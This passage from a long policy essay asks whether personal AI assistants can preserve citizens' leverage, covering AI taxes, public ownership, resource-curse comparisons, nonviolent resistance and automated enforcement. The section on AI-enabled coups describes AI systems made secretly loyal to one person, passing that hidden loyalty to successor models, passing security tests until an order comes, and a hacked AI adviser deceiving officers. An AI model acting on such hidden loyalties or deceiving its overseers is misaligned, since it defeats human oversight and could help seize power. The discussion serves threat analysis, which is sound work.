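| Ruler's promise, with 25% probability | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| Ruler's promise, with 75% probability | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% |
| Citizen's promise, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

A 25 percent chance of enforcement made almost no difference, while a 75 percent chance raised joint earnings by about 30 percent compared with no enforcement. When the citizen could make a binding promise to pay, about half of the rulers gave up power, and those pairs earned 2.48 of a possible 2.50 points.

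Students cooperated more than the theory predicted when promises weren't binding, and Galiani and colleagues suggest that altruism and reciprocity partly explain why. People who run states may be less generous than students playing for a few dollars. The experiment also had a computer that could force a ruler to keep a promise, and citizens have no such enforcer when they deal with a real ruler. The experiment supports the claim that enforcement matters but cannot show where enforcement would come from.

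Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would deter governments, because "it's harder to steal what is clearly priced and publicly recorded". He would have AI systems monitor public spending as it happens and look for signs that an industry has captured its regulator. He imagines a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party and has to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. The billionaire could still bribe an official, but people could compare the secret deal with the public offers, and automated audits would make bribery riskier.

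This is a good answer for officials who fear courts, voters or their own colleagues, since all of these need evidence to punish anyone. It is much weaker for a ruler who fears none of them, because even a perfect record of what he took cannot make him return it. The result for 25 percent enforcement is also a reason for caution, although a laboratory game cannot show how much transparency is enough in a real country.

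### When states and companies have assistants too

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit supposes that everyone gets an AI representative loyal to them alone. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work and decisions that institutions now need them for. Kulveit asks whether companies and states would have representatives too. If not, the scenario has to explain how ordinary people got loyal AI while the US government and the AI companies didn't. If so, some representatives will be much more powerful than others, because their owners can spend more on computing.

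Kulveit imagines that individuals hold 60 percent of the world's agency, roughly its capacity to pursue goals, and that companies and states hold 20 percent each. One can extend his example by supposing that AI doubles what individuals can do and multiplies what companies and states can do by ten. Individuals' share then falls to 23 percent, even though each person is twice as capable.

Kulveit thinks AI will add to the advantage companies already have from hiring better lawyers than most people can. Companies today rely on human thinking, so a tenant faces at most the best person the company can put on her case, and a clever tenant can sometimes outsmart that person. If she has a cheap model and the company has a stronger one with far more computing time, he expects her to lose.

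He admits this isn't certain, because nobody has a good theory of how differences in reasoning ability affect bargaining. His research group tried to study it by having AI systems negotiate with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites some early evidence that weaker agents do predictably worse against stronger ones.

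Kulveit also expects companies to gain more than individuals from moving their thinking onto AI. A company spreads its thinking across many employees, who lose information as they pass it along and slow down decisions. AI systems could share what they know and act together. A human brain is already good at running one person, so an individual has fewer of these problems to fix.

In his view, giving everyone equally capable agents would not settle the matter. A company's agents all pursue the company's goals, whereas the agents of 120 tenants work for people who may want repairs, lower rent or a payment to leave. Krier expects agents to overcome this problem almost instantly, and they probably can find out very quickly what everyone wants. But some tenants will still have to accept less than they hoped for, and the company can make a separate offer to any who refuse.

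Kulveit still hopes personal representatives help at the margin, and prefers having them to a world in which only companies and states have AI representation. In the contest illustration, if the company has a multiplier of 10, tenants have about a 1 percent chance of winning without AI and about a 5 percent chance with a multiplier of 5. Their assistant makes them almost five times as likely to win, but they are worse off than before anyone had AI.

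He thinks people will also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. He may be right, but this raises Acemoglu's problem again, because citizens would have to keep such a state loyal with no higher authority to enforce the arrangement.

### Local knowledge and central control

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because they could never gather the knowledge they needed. People on the spot hold much of that knowledge and may be unable to put it into words. Krier uses this argument to support his preference for bargaining between neighbours over rules from a distant official. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens Hayek's argument.

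One of their examples is a café that belongs to a chain. The local manager has more reason to learn her neighbourhood's tastes if she owns the shop and its ovens, because the effort then pays off even if she falls out with the chain. As long as that knowledge stays in her head, the café creates more value when she owns it. But AI can turn much of what she knows into data that headquarters can copy. Headquarters can then own both the ovens and the knowledge, and coordinate the café with the rest of the chain.

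Headquarters also has to be able to use all that information. Human managers can follow only so many cafés at once, and AI raises the limit. In a model with N identical cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, central ownership is sure to create more value when

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

In this formula, λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of local effort, and α is the share of that value that a manager could achieve without headquarters. With 100 cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle 20 cafés, coordination has to make local effort about six times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters handle 80, a factor of about 1.5 is enough.

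Retail chains began to centralise in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not make it. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there came to decide what each shop would stock.

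American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017, according to figures that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite. They also cite research linking heavy spending on information technology to larger firms and more concentrated industries. These trends fit their theory, but other causes may have contributed, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the past may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

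Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. AI may handle rare situations badly because it has seen few examples of them. Signals take time to travel, which matters when a machine has to react within milliseconds. Laws may require a human decision, and people may insist on a human judge even if a machine would do as well. AI can also spread knowledge from the centre to local decision-makers. An independent café could use it to get sales forecasts that only a large chain could once afford, a gain of the kind that optimists about personal assistants expect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but still expect central control to win where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

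Their argument explains how the fourth premise works, and it applies even to people who are not in a dispute with anyone. A manager at a chain has leverage if only she understands her customers, because the chain would lose that knowledge if she left. Once the chain's AI system has learned what she knows, the chain can replace her more easily. Her own AI assistant may make her better at her job without restoring that leverage.

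Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect this kind of concentration to affect politics. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and companies whose AI selects and summarises the news gain influence over public debate. If AI makes people's skills less valuable, they may also invest less in education, which could weaken their ability to take part in democracy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends more on whether the people who gain power remain accountable than on centralisation itself.

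## The case that citizens need votes, work or property as well as AI

A third position combines parts of both cases. On this view, a personal AI assistant is worth having, but it gives leverage only to people who also have something the powerful need or cannot lawfully take.

Suppose the tenants' assistants organise the rent strike of 120 households, which costs the company 60 percent of its income from the building. The company then fills the basement with servers that earn nine times as much as all the flats. The same strike now costs it 6 percent of that income. The assistants are just as good at organising and just as many neighbours have joined, but the company depends much less on their rent.

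*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists the checks that people have on the state and on companies. They can check the state through votes, protest, civil disobedience and jury nullification, in which jurors refuse to convict even when the law supports conviction. They can check companies through strikes, lawsuits, bad publicity and buying elsewhere. An AI assistant could help with nearly all of these. But a strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, a boycott only if customers have money to withhold, and a vote only if incumbents who lose leave office.

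### Why governments bargain with people who pay taxes

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power through votes or the threat of revolt. A government that lives on taxed work earns more when its citizens become more productive, so it has a selfish reason to build schools and roads and run reliable courts. Educated, better-paid citizens can then demand more from it.

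*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument and adds that states have also needed soldiers and officials. Governments had a reason to pay for public education and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may have done more than elections to keep states serving their people, though it is harder to notice because no modern state has been without it.

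The nearest thing to an exception is a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Its rulers can pay for the government without taxing their citizens much, so they gain little by making those citizens more productive. Many economists see this as one cause of the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

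Drago and Laine expect income from AI to work like income from oil. Companies would replace workers with AI, governments would tax the companies, and nobody in power would earn a return from preparing people for jobs. Drago and Laine accept some critics' point that parents may always want human teachers, but ask who would still have a reason to fund the schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

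A formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood gives a sense of the possible change. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use it to express the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε describes how sensitive the taxable work is to the tax. Set ε at 0.5 for illustration. If owners of capital receive 40 percent of income, the maximum is about 46 percent. If they receive 90 percent, it is under 10 percent. A government that spends 40 percent of national income could in theory live entirely on taxed work in the first case, but would have to find three-quarters of its money elsewhere in the second.

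*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that growth from AI could enlarge the tax base, so that governments collect more without raising rates and spend it on schools, transport and health. That may well happen, and it would mean the money was there to look after people who no longer work, but Drago and Laine doubt that governments would have a reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people grow richer and still vote, but have less and less say over what the government does. This would happen without anyone plotting it if each ministry and company found AI cheaper than people.

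### How far the comparison with oil holds

Oil affects countries differently. The Intelligence Curse cites a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Each country had a single autocratic ruler from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they fear revolt. If they are right, a ruler who doesn't need workers may still provide for them, but only while the workers pose a threat of revolt.

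Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people have benefited. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and the economist Steinar Holden doubts how far other countries can copy it. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not.

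This is good news for established democracies, but about 70 percent of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Norway is therefore evidence that voters who are also workers can keep control of a very large resource income, but not that they could do so if the state hardly needed their work.

Some researchers dispute the resource curse. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts, using records that go back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian. They argued that earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for an effect of oil. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that foreign companies had kept.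 If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI income depends largely on who collects it, since a government can't live on income it can't get hold of.

Unlike an oil company, which has to go where the oil is, an AI company can serve a country from abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models who gains from AI and treats the foreign-owned share of the technology as the deciding factor. A country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI could have the problems of a rentier state without the income that such states get from their resources.

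Drago and Laine think the resource curse would be stronger with AI. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run the government and the army. AI might eventually remove both limits. This argument depends on AI replacing nearly all work, including physical work. If companies still need many people for jobs that AI does badly, those people keep some leverage, and so do the schools that train them.

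### The vote as a promise that outlasts a threat

If work stops giving people leverage, the vote becomes more important. In an influential account, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution, and that promises alone would not have prevented it.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a revolt would gain workers 4 units of income a year for ten years, or 40 in all. The elite can afford to pay them at most 10 in any one year. If workers had the vote, they would tax the elite 5 a year.

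| When workers are able to revolt | What the elite can credibly offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 4 a year | Payments, but no vote |
| This year only | At most 10, this year | Elite extends the vote, worth 50 |
| Never | Nothing it has any need to offer | Neither payments nor the vote |

When the threat of revolt is permanent, workers can believe a promise of yearly payments because they can revolt in any year the money doesn't arrive. When the threat is temporary, perhaps because a war or a bad harvest has brought crowds into the street, workers know the elite can stop paying once everyone has gone home. Ten units today are not enough to prevent a revolt worth 40, but the vote is enough because it gives workers legal power that lasts after they can no longer threaten to revolt.

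Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, builds on this account and estimates how long such moments last. In his model, people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and they gradually get used to the fall. If the shock is eight times as large as the smallest one that would make them revolt, its effect has to halve three times before they stay at home. Ova cites research on happiness to estimate that people get halfway used to a change in 1.4 to 3.1 years, so in this example the opportunity for revolt lasts roughly four to nine years. He also argues that personalised news feeds make revolt less likely, because people who share a grievance can no longer see that everyone else shares it. An AI assistant that tells users what their neighbours think might help them see this, if they trust it.

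If AI makes revolt hopeless, for instance because machines replace soldiers and police, people without the vote are in the bottom row of the table, and the elite has no reason to give it to them. People who already have the vote are better placed, because Acemoglu and Robinson's argument relies on it being harder to withdraw than a promise. But it is hard to withdraw partly because trying might start a revolt. Courts, rival parties and officials who believe in elections would still make withdrawal difficult, and in an old democracy they may be strong enough to prevent it, though the model does not guarantee this.

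Votes also matter a great deal while people still work. In 2019, according to OECD figures that Ova cites, incomes before taxes and benefits were about equally unequal in the United States, Britain and Finland, with Gini scores between 0.505 and 0.512 (0 means everyone has the same income, and 1 means one person has it all). After taxes and benefits, the United States scored 0.395, Britain 0.366 and Finland 0.273. Ova warns that the scores before taxes and benefits are so similar partly because of differences in pensions and employment. Even so, all three governments rely largely on taxes on work, and their citizens get very different amounts back.

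### Remedies, and who could repeal them

People who hold this middle position want to secure new sources of leverage while citizens still have the old ones. Each of their proposals is a law, so it lasts only as long as the people who could repeal it are willing to leave it alone. Hadshar warns that powerful people might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

**Taxes on AI use.** Several American proposals would tax AI by how much people use it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* lists a 10 percent surcharge proposed by Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, to be set aside for displaced workers, and a 3 percent levy on revenue proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider would pay 10 cents on each dollar it bills. The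 cloud company that runs the computers would check the token count. If that check failed, the government would charge an average rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The country where people use the AI would get the money, even if the computers are elsewhere.

People who run models on their own machines could escape this tax, and Irwin and colleagues worry that countries with leading AI companies might veto it. The proposal would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. Taken literally, this means the tenant would pay tax on her assistant while her landlord's company would pay none on the AI it uses for business.

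A tax on AI pays for benefits but does not make the state depend on its citizens again. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a government distributes AI wealth to people who contribute little tax, it gains leverage over them. In the United States, the tax would also be fairly easy to repeal. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list as an advantage that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, but a later Congress could repeal them the same way.

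**Public or shared ownership.** Owners receive a company's profits and can vote on what it does, so some politicians want the public to own part of the AI industry. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would make AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales give half their shares to a public fund. Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion, so the limit would be $350 billion, which fits the roughly $1,000 per person he expects at first. But the fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders admits that many AI firms make no profit yet.

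The voting shares would let the public block a decision, which a tax does not. But seven people, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast those votes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*, they would have sweeping influence over the AI industry and the wider American economy. A president who controlled the board would gain influence over the companies as well as the government. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may welcome a public stake as insurance against regulation. That is plausible, because a government that relies on AI dividends loses money when it restrains AI companies.

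Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Even if it passed, a later Congress could stop the payments or sell the shares. Amodei has suggested universal capital accounts as another option. If people owned the assets in their accounts outright, a government that wanted them back would have to take property from millions of people, many of whom would sue. But some owners would sell early, probably starting with those who most needed cash.

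Another remedy is to guarantee people compute or agents. Krier's vouchers would pay for an agent for people who can't afford one. *The Intelligence Curse* goes further by proposing agents that earn money for their users. Each agent would learn one person's judgement and local knowledge and work for them, and the state would tax the person's income instead of the agent's activity. This proposal comes closest of these remedies to restoring the old bargain, because the government would again depend on taxes from its citizens.

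Earning a living through a personal AI agent works only if customers want something that the agent can offer and a company's own AI cannot. If AI systems learn the local knowledge too, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, customers can bypass the agent's user. Drago and Laine would forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. This would keep legal ownership with humans but wouldn't spread it widely. A legislature can also weaken a compute voucher without repealing it. If the voucher's value stays the same while companies buy ten times as much compute, each citizen's share falls to about a tenth of what it was relative to the companies'. Drago and Laine hope that people will eventually have powerful chips at home, which a government would have to confiscate one by one, though the chips would slowly become outdated.

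**A right to representation by an agent.** A law could require courts, tax offices and large companies to deal with a person's AI agent much as they deal with a lawyer. A landlord could not then insist that a tenant phone during office hours, and a benefits office could not reject a form because an agent had filled it in. Kulveit and Douglas have proposed "digital advocates", a related idea in which policymakers could consult AI systems that represent people's values and opinions.

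Digital advocates and a right to use an AI agent would make it easier for people to be heard, but neither would oblige anyone to agree with them. A politician sure of re-election could consult a million digital advocates and ignore them all. The right to an agent would help a tenant most if she already had another right for the agent to invoke, such as a minimum notice period. A legislature could repeal both rights by an ordinary vote. A constitution could protect them from a passing majority, and Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty on governments to meet people's basic needs. Even then, if the government refused to obey a court order, someone would have to enforce it.

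## Whether rulers still need people to enforce their orders

A court order has no effect until officers carry it out, and officers can refuse. Soldiers can also refuse when a ruler tells them to clear a square. Force consists largely of other people's obedience, so even a ruler with 100,000 soldiers depends on their willingness to leave their barracks. This is a serious problem for the view that force decides political disputes.

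In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people so easily govern the many, since the many are always physically stronger. He concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them, including their subjects' beliefs that the ruler has a right to rule and that obeying benefits them. Hume thought this held even for despots, since a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to win over his own soldiers. The example also limits the argument, because a despot who keeps his soldiers' support can do without everyone else's.

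The political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished power from violence in *On Violence* (1970). Power in her sense is people's ability to act together, and it lasts only while the group does. Violence depends on tools such as guns, but people have to use them, so even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers who go along with him. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which might let one man with a button destroy anyone he liked.

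Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the idea into a strategy in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler needs skilled staff, money, information and the means to punish people, and Sharp argued that all of these depend on cooperation. A campaign that persuades enough clerks, railway workers, taxpayers and police to stop cooperating can therefore bring a ruler down without weapons.

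Sharp argues that a ruler depends on nearly everyone, while Hume describes a despot who depends only on his soldiers. If AI replaced soldiers, Hume's despot would no longer depend on anyone. Sharp's ruler would still need other workers, at least until AI replaced them too and people lost the leverage they get from working and paying taxes.

### Unarmed uprisings and the soldiers who face them

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared over 100 nonviolent campaigns with over 200 violent ones to learn why unarmed campaigns had won political concessions in countries such as Serbia, Georgia and Nepal while armed insurgencies dragged on in some of the same countries. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent, according to the encyclopedia article *Erica Chenoweth*. An article in Diplomatic Courier gives rates of about 50 and 25 percent for 1900 to 2015.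 The gap remains after allowing for weak states, levels of democracy and some governments' reluctance to use violence against their own people.

Unarmed campaigns also attract about 11 times as many people as armed ones, on average. A bigger crowd can stop more trains and close more shops, and it is more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives. Chenoweth told the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, that large numbers matter because they can lead to shifts in loyalty. A common example is Serbia in 2000, where the security forces' loyalty shifted after Slobodan Milošević claimed to have won an election. Chenoweth told the Harvard Gazette that a successful campaign needs four things, including a large, varied and lasting turnout, and loyalty shifts among elites and especially the security forces.

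This doesn't prove that defections cause success on their own. Soldiers may change sides because they can already see the ruler losing. About half of the nonviolent campaigns failed even though every army at the time was made up of people.

Unarmed campaigns have since become less successful. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's finding that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 percent of violent ones since 2010 had succeeded. Nonviolent revolutions were still about four times as likely to succeed as violent ones.

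*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) argues that nonviolent movements became less successful because governments learned to respond more cleverly and the movements' own structure and abilities changed. According to research described by Waging Nonviolence (2017), governments reinforced the loyalty of elites, infiltrated and divided opposition movements, and became better at keeping their security forces from defecting. Meanwhile, more of the mainly peaceful movements included people who destroyed property or fought in the streets. Rulers were therefore getting better at keeping human enforcers obedient well before they had machines to replace them.

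### Madagascar and Iran

In Madagascar, President Andry Rajoelina lost power after enough soldiers refused to enforce his orders. Young people began protesting on September 25, 2025, and at least 22 people died in the first weeks, according to UN figures that Rajoelina disputed. On October 11, soldiers from an army unit called CAPSAT announced that they would refuse any order to shoot demonstrators. They joined thousands of people in the capital (AFP, *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway*, 2025), after clashing with gendarmes on the way, as DW reported. The next day, CAPSAT claimed command of all the country's forces. Rajoelina fled, parliament voted to impeach him, and on October 14 a colonel announced on national radio and television that the army had taken power, according to Taha (2025), in *Madagascar protests*.

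DW's *Madagascar* (2025) explains that CAPSAT runs the army's personnel management, administration, logistics and technical services. It is not a front-line combat unit. Rajoelina had tried to protect himself by placing loyal officers in other units, according to political risk analyst Rose Mumanya, but CAPSAT stayed outside his influence. The unit had also supported the revolt that brought him to power in 2009. The protesters removed their president, but officers then took charge. When a ruler depends on soldiers' consent, the soldiers may use that leverage for themselves.

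Iran's government faced a much larger movement and survived it. Merchants in Tehran closed their shops on December 28, 2025, over inflation and the falling currency, and protests against the regime soon spread to 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) calls them the largest wave since 1979. They peaked on January 8, when the authorities cut off the internet and telephone lines. Security forces used batons and firearms, and the bulletin records only one more protest in January after the 14th.

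Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The authorities reported 3,117 deaths, while Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) documented at least 3,428 killings and put the real number much higher. Another monitoring group, which the British bulletin cites, had confirmed 6,221 deaths by January 28 and was still investigating 17,091 more.

Some of the people ordered to fire refused. The Media Line reports that one member of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's clerical regime, stopped going to work on January 8 and did not return. But one refusal does not stop a crackdown, and Nakhoul (2026) found no signs of a split in the security elite on January 13. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* also reported few credible signs of high-level defections. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) thinks the authorities kept their forces loyal partly by presenting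 the protests as a foreign plot.

OSW also cites reports that Iran brought in up to 5,000 Shia militia fighters from Iraq. Foreign fighters have fewer relatives in the crowd and less to fear from neighbours afterwards. Rulers have long known this, and the Egyptian soldiers in Hume's example were mostly slaves from abroad. A machine would be even better suited to suppressing a crowd, because it has no family ties.

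The examples of these two countries show that a refusal has to spread to succeed, though two cases are too few to explain why some forces defect and others don't. A soldier may be executed if he refuses alone but may end up in the government if his whole unit refuses with him, so each soldier has to guess what the others will do.

### How machines could take over

*Automated enforcement* is surveillance, policing or military action in which machines do the work and few people are in a position to refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if AI could replace soldiers and officials altogether. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that do physical work. They stressed in April 2025 that existing AI was far from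 this.

The argument starts, like Hume's, from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, so power is never entirely in one person's hands. Advanced AI could take over these jobs, and its owners could make it loyal to one person.

| What a ruler needs | How people can withhold it | What AI could do instead | Who might still refuse |
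|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting and policing | Refuse to fire, desert | Operate armed drones and robots | People who repair, arm and launch them |
| Watching the population | Look away, warn friends | Search video, messages and records | People who run the databases |
| Administration | Delay, leak, resign | Process files and make decisions | People who program the software |
| Command | Withhold support, alert others | Plan operations and pass on orders | Officers who share control of the machines |
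| Weapons production | Strike, report what they see | Design weapons and run factories | Suppliers of chips, power and materials |

Forethought expects AI to eventually do much of the work in the last column too. Until then, a ruler with an automated force would still need people to maintain, supply, program and command it, but far fewer of them.

Suppose 300 technicians can keep machines running that do the work of 10,000 police. A bonus of $50,000 each would cost the ruler $15 million for the technicians, compared with $500 million for the police. He can also vet 300 people much more carefully than 10,000. The technicians may work in a depot far from any protest and never see the protesters. But each technician matters more. A walkout by 30 people would take away a tenth of the technicians, compared with 0.3 percent of the police.

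A personal AI assistant does not give its user a role in enforcing orders. It can tell a protester that an order to disperse is illegal and find her a lawyer, but a drone can still enforce the order without her cooperation. An assistant could help a soldier or technician more, because they can refuse to do work that enforcement depends on. It might explain what the law says about an order or what has happened to people who refused one. As machines take over this work, fewer users will be able to refuse it.

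### Whose orders the machines would obey

Replacing soldiers with AI may not help a ruler if the AI refuses to take part in a coup. Forethought describes several ways it might obey anyway.

The simplest way for robots to end up obeying illegal orders is through open loyalty to a leader. During a dangerous rivalry with another country, a government might buy robots in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, might insist that they obey his orders, and the developers might train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. The robots could then obey some illegal orders because of an ordinary dispute over the chain of command, without anyone having plotted it.

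AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might replace most of the engineers with obedient AI systems and tell those systems to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would pass the hidden loyalty on to later ones, including military systems, which would behave normally in security tests until he gave an order. Forethought says that developers can already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but that this deception was still basic and easy to detect in 2025. Auditors could also get better at detecting it.

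A small group might instead keep the best AI to itself and use it to hack the army's machines, or to design and build weapons in secret. A private army has always been hard to hide because building one takes many people, any of whom might talk. Automated factories would make most of those people unnecessary.

Forethought points out that coups don't require a whole army. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army didn't step in. In one of its scenarios, most officers still command human soldiers but rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells every officer at once that the coup already has broad support, which leaves them no reason to resist. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments might lose control of AI they depend on, also draws on research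 showing that visible signs of control influence whether military units comply.

Rulers could also use AI to reduce their dependence on officials more slowly, through ordinary government work. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. Suppose a tax office can examine only 1 percent of returns, and an official refuses to single out opposition politicians. With cheap AI, the office could examine every return and let the president's staff decide which errors to prosecute. Every case might be legally sound, and no tax official would have had to choose whom to investigate.

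### Helping enforcers and replacing them

Most of the technology that police and armies now use helps people do their jobs faster. Software suggests whom to arrest or what to bomb, a person approves the suggestion, and often another person carries it out. A system replaces its operators only when it can pick a target and strike without human intervention. The difference matters because a person who has to act can refuse.

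But faster tools can weaken that check too. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 police to clear a city's main square, and only 50 of them would fire on the crowd. If drones and software let each officer do the work of five, he needs 200 and is still 150 short. If each can do the work of twenty, the 50 loyal officers are enough, although a person still makes every decision to fire. So the number of people who have to agree matters, as well as whether a human is involved.

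The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, shows how fast human decisions have become. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled intelligence and command platform. If 20 teams had divided the targets and checked them during those 24 hours, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners may have checked many of them in advance, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators get an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

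One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry by November 26. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision.

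He may be right, but that person could have acted as a check only with enough time and information to see that the target was a school. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. That is a reasonable view about preventing mistakes, but a check afterwards comes too late to restrain a ruler. The soldiers in Madagascar mattered because they refused beforehand. Bombing a foreign enemy also tests soldiers' loyalty much less than firing on their own neighbours does, so the war is weak evidence about how AI would perform in a crackdown at home.

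The Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone programmes together in an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct American forces (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). An internal memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027, as the date for it to begin operating. Congress must approve a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

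The memo describes a mission to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. A drone can still have a pilot on the ground, so the plan does not by itself take people out of the decision to fire. But it puts more of the machines under one headquarters, which might make them easier to oversee and also easier for one person to misuse.

The American military needs a senior official's approval to use lethal weapons that choose their own targets, The Cipher Brief reports, and critics doubt that this rule would hold under the pressure of fast machine warfare. The rule also protects against accidents better than against a coup, because it gives the decision to people near the top, whom a president may have chosen for their loyalty, and takes it away from the many ordinary soldiers who might have refused.

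*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the rules should cover software as well as drones. It would define an autonomous weapon as any system that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action, including software that directs other weapons. This would close an obvious gap, because a program that chooses targets for a thousand simple drones may matter more than anything inside the drones.

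Police technology has so far mostly helped officers rather than replacing them. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent camera drones to emergency calls since 2018, but officers still make the arrests. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI can support authoritarian rule, cites live facial recognition by British police and automatic licence plate readers in the United States. Police use these systems to find people. The systems replace people who used to watch the streets, some of whom might have ignored what they saw, but an officer still has to make the arrest.

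### What the UN decided

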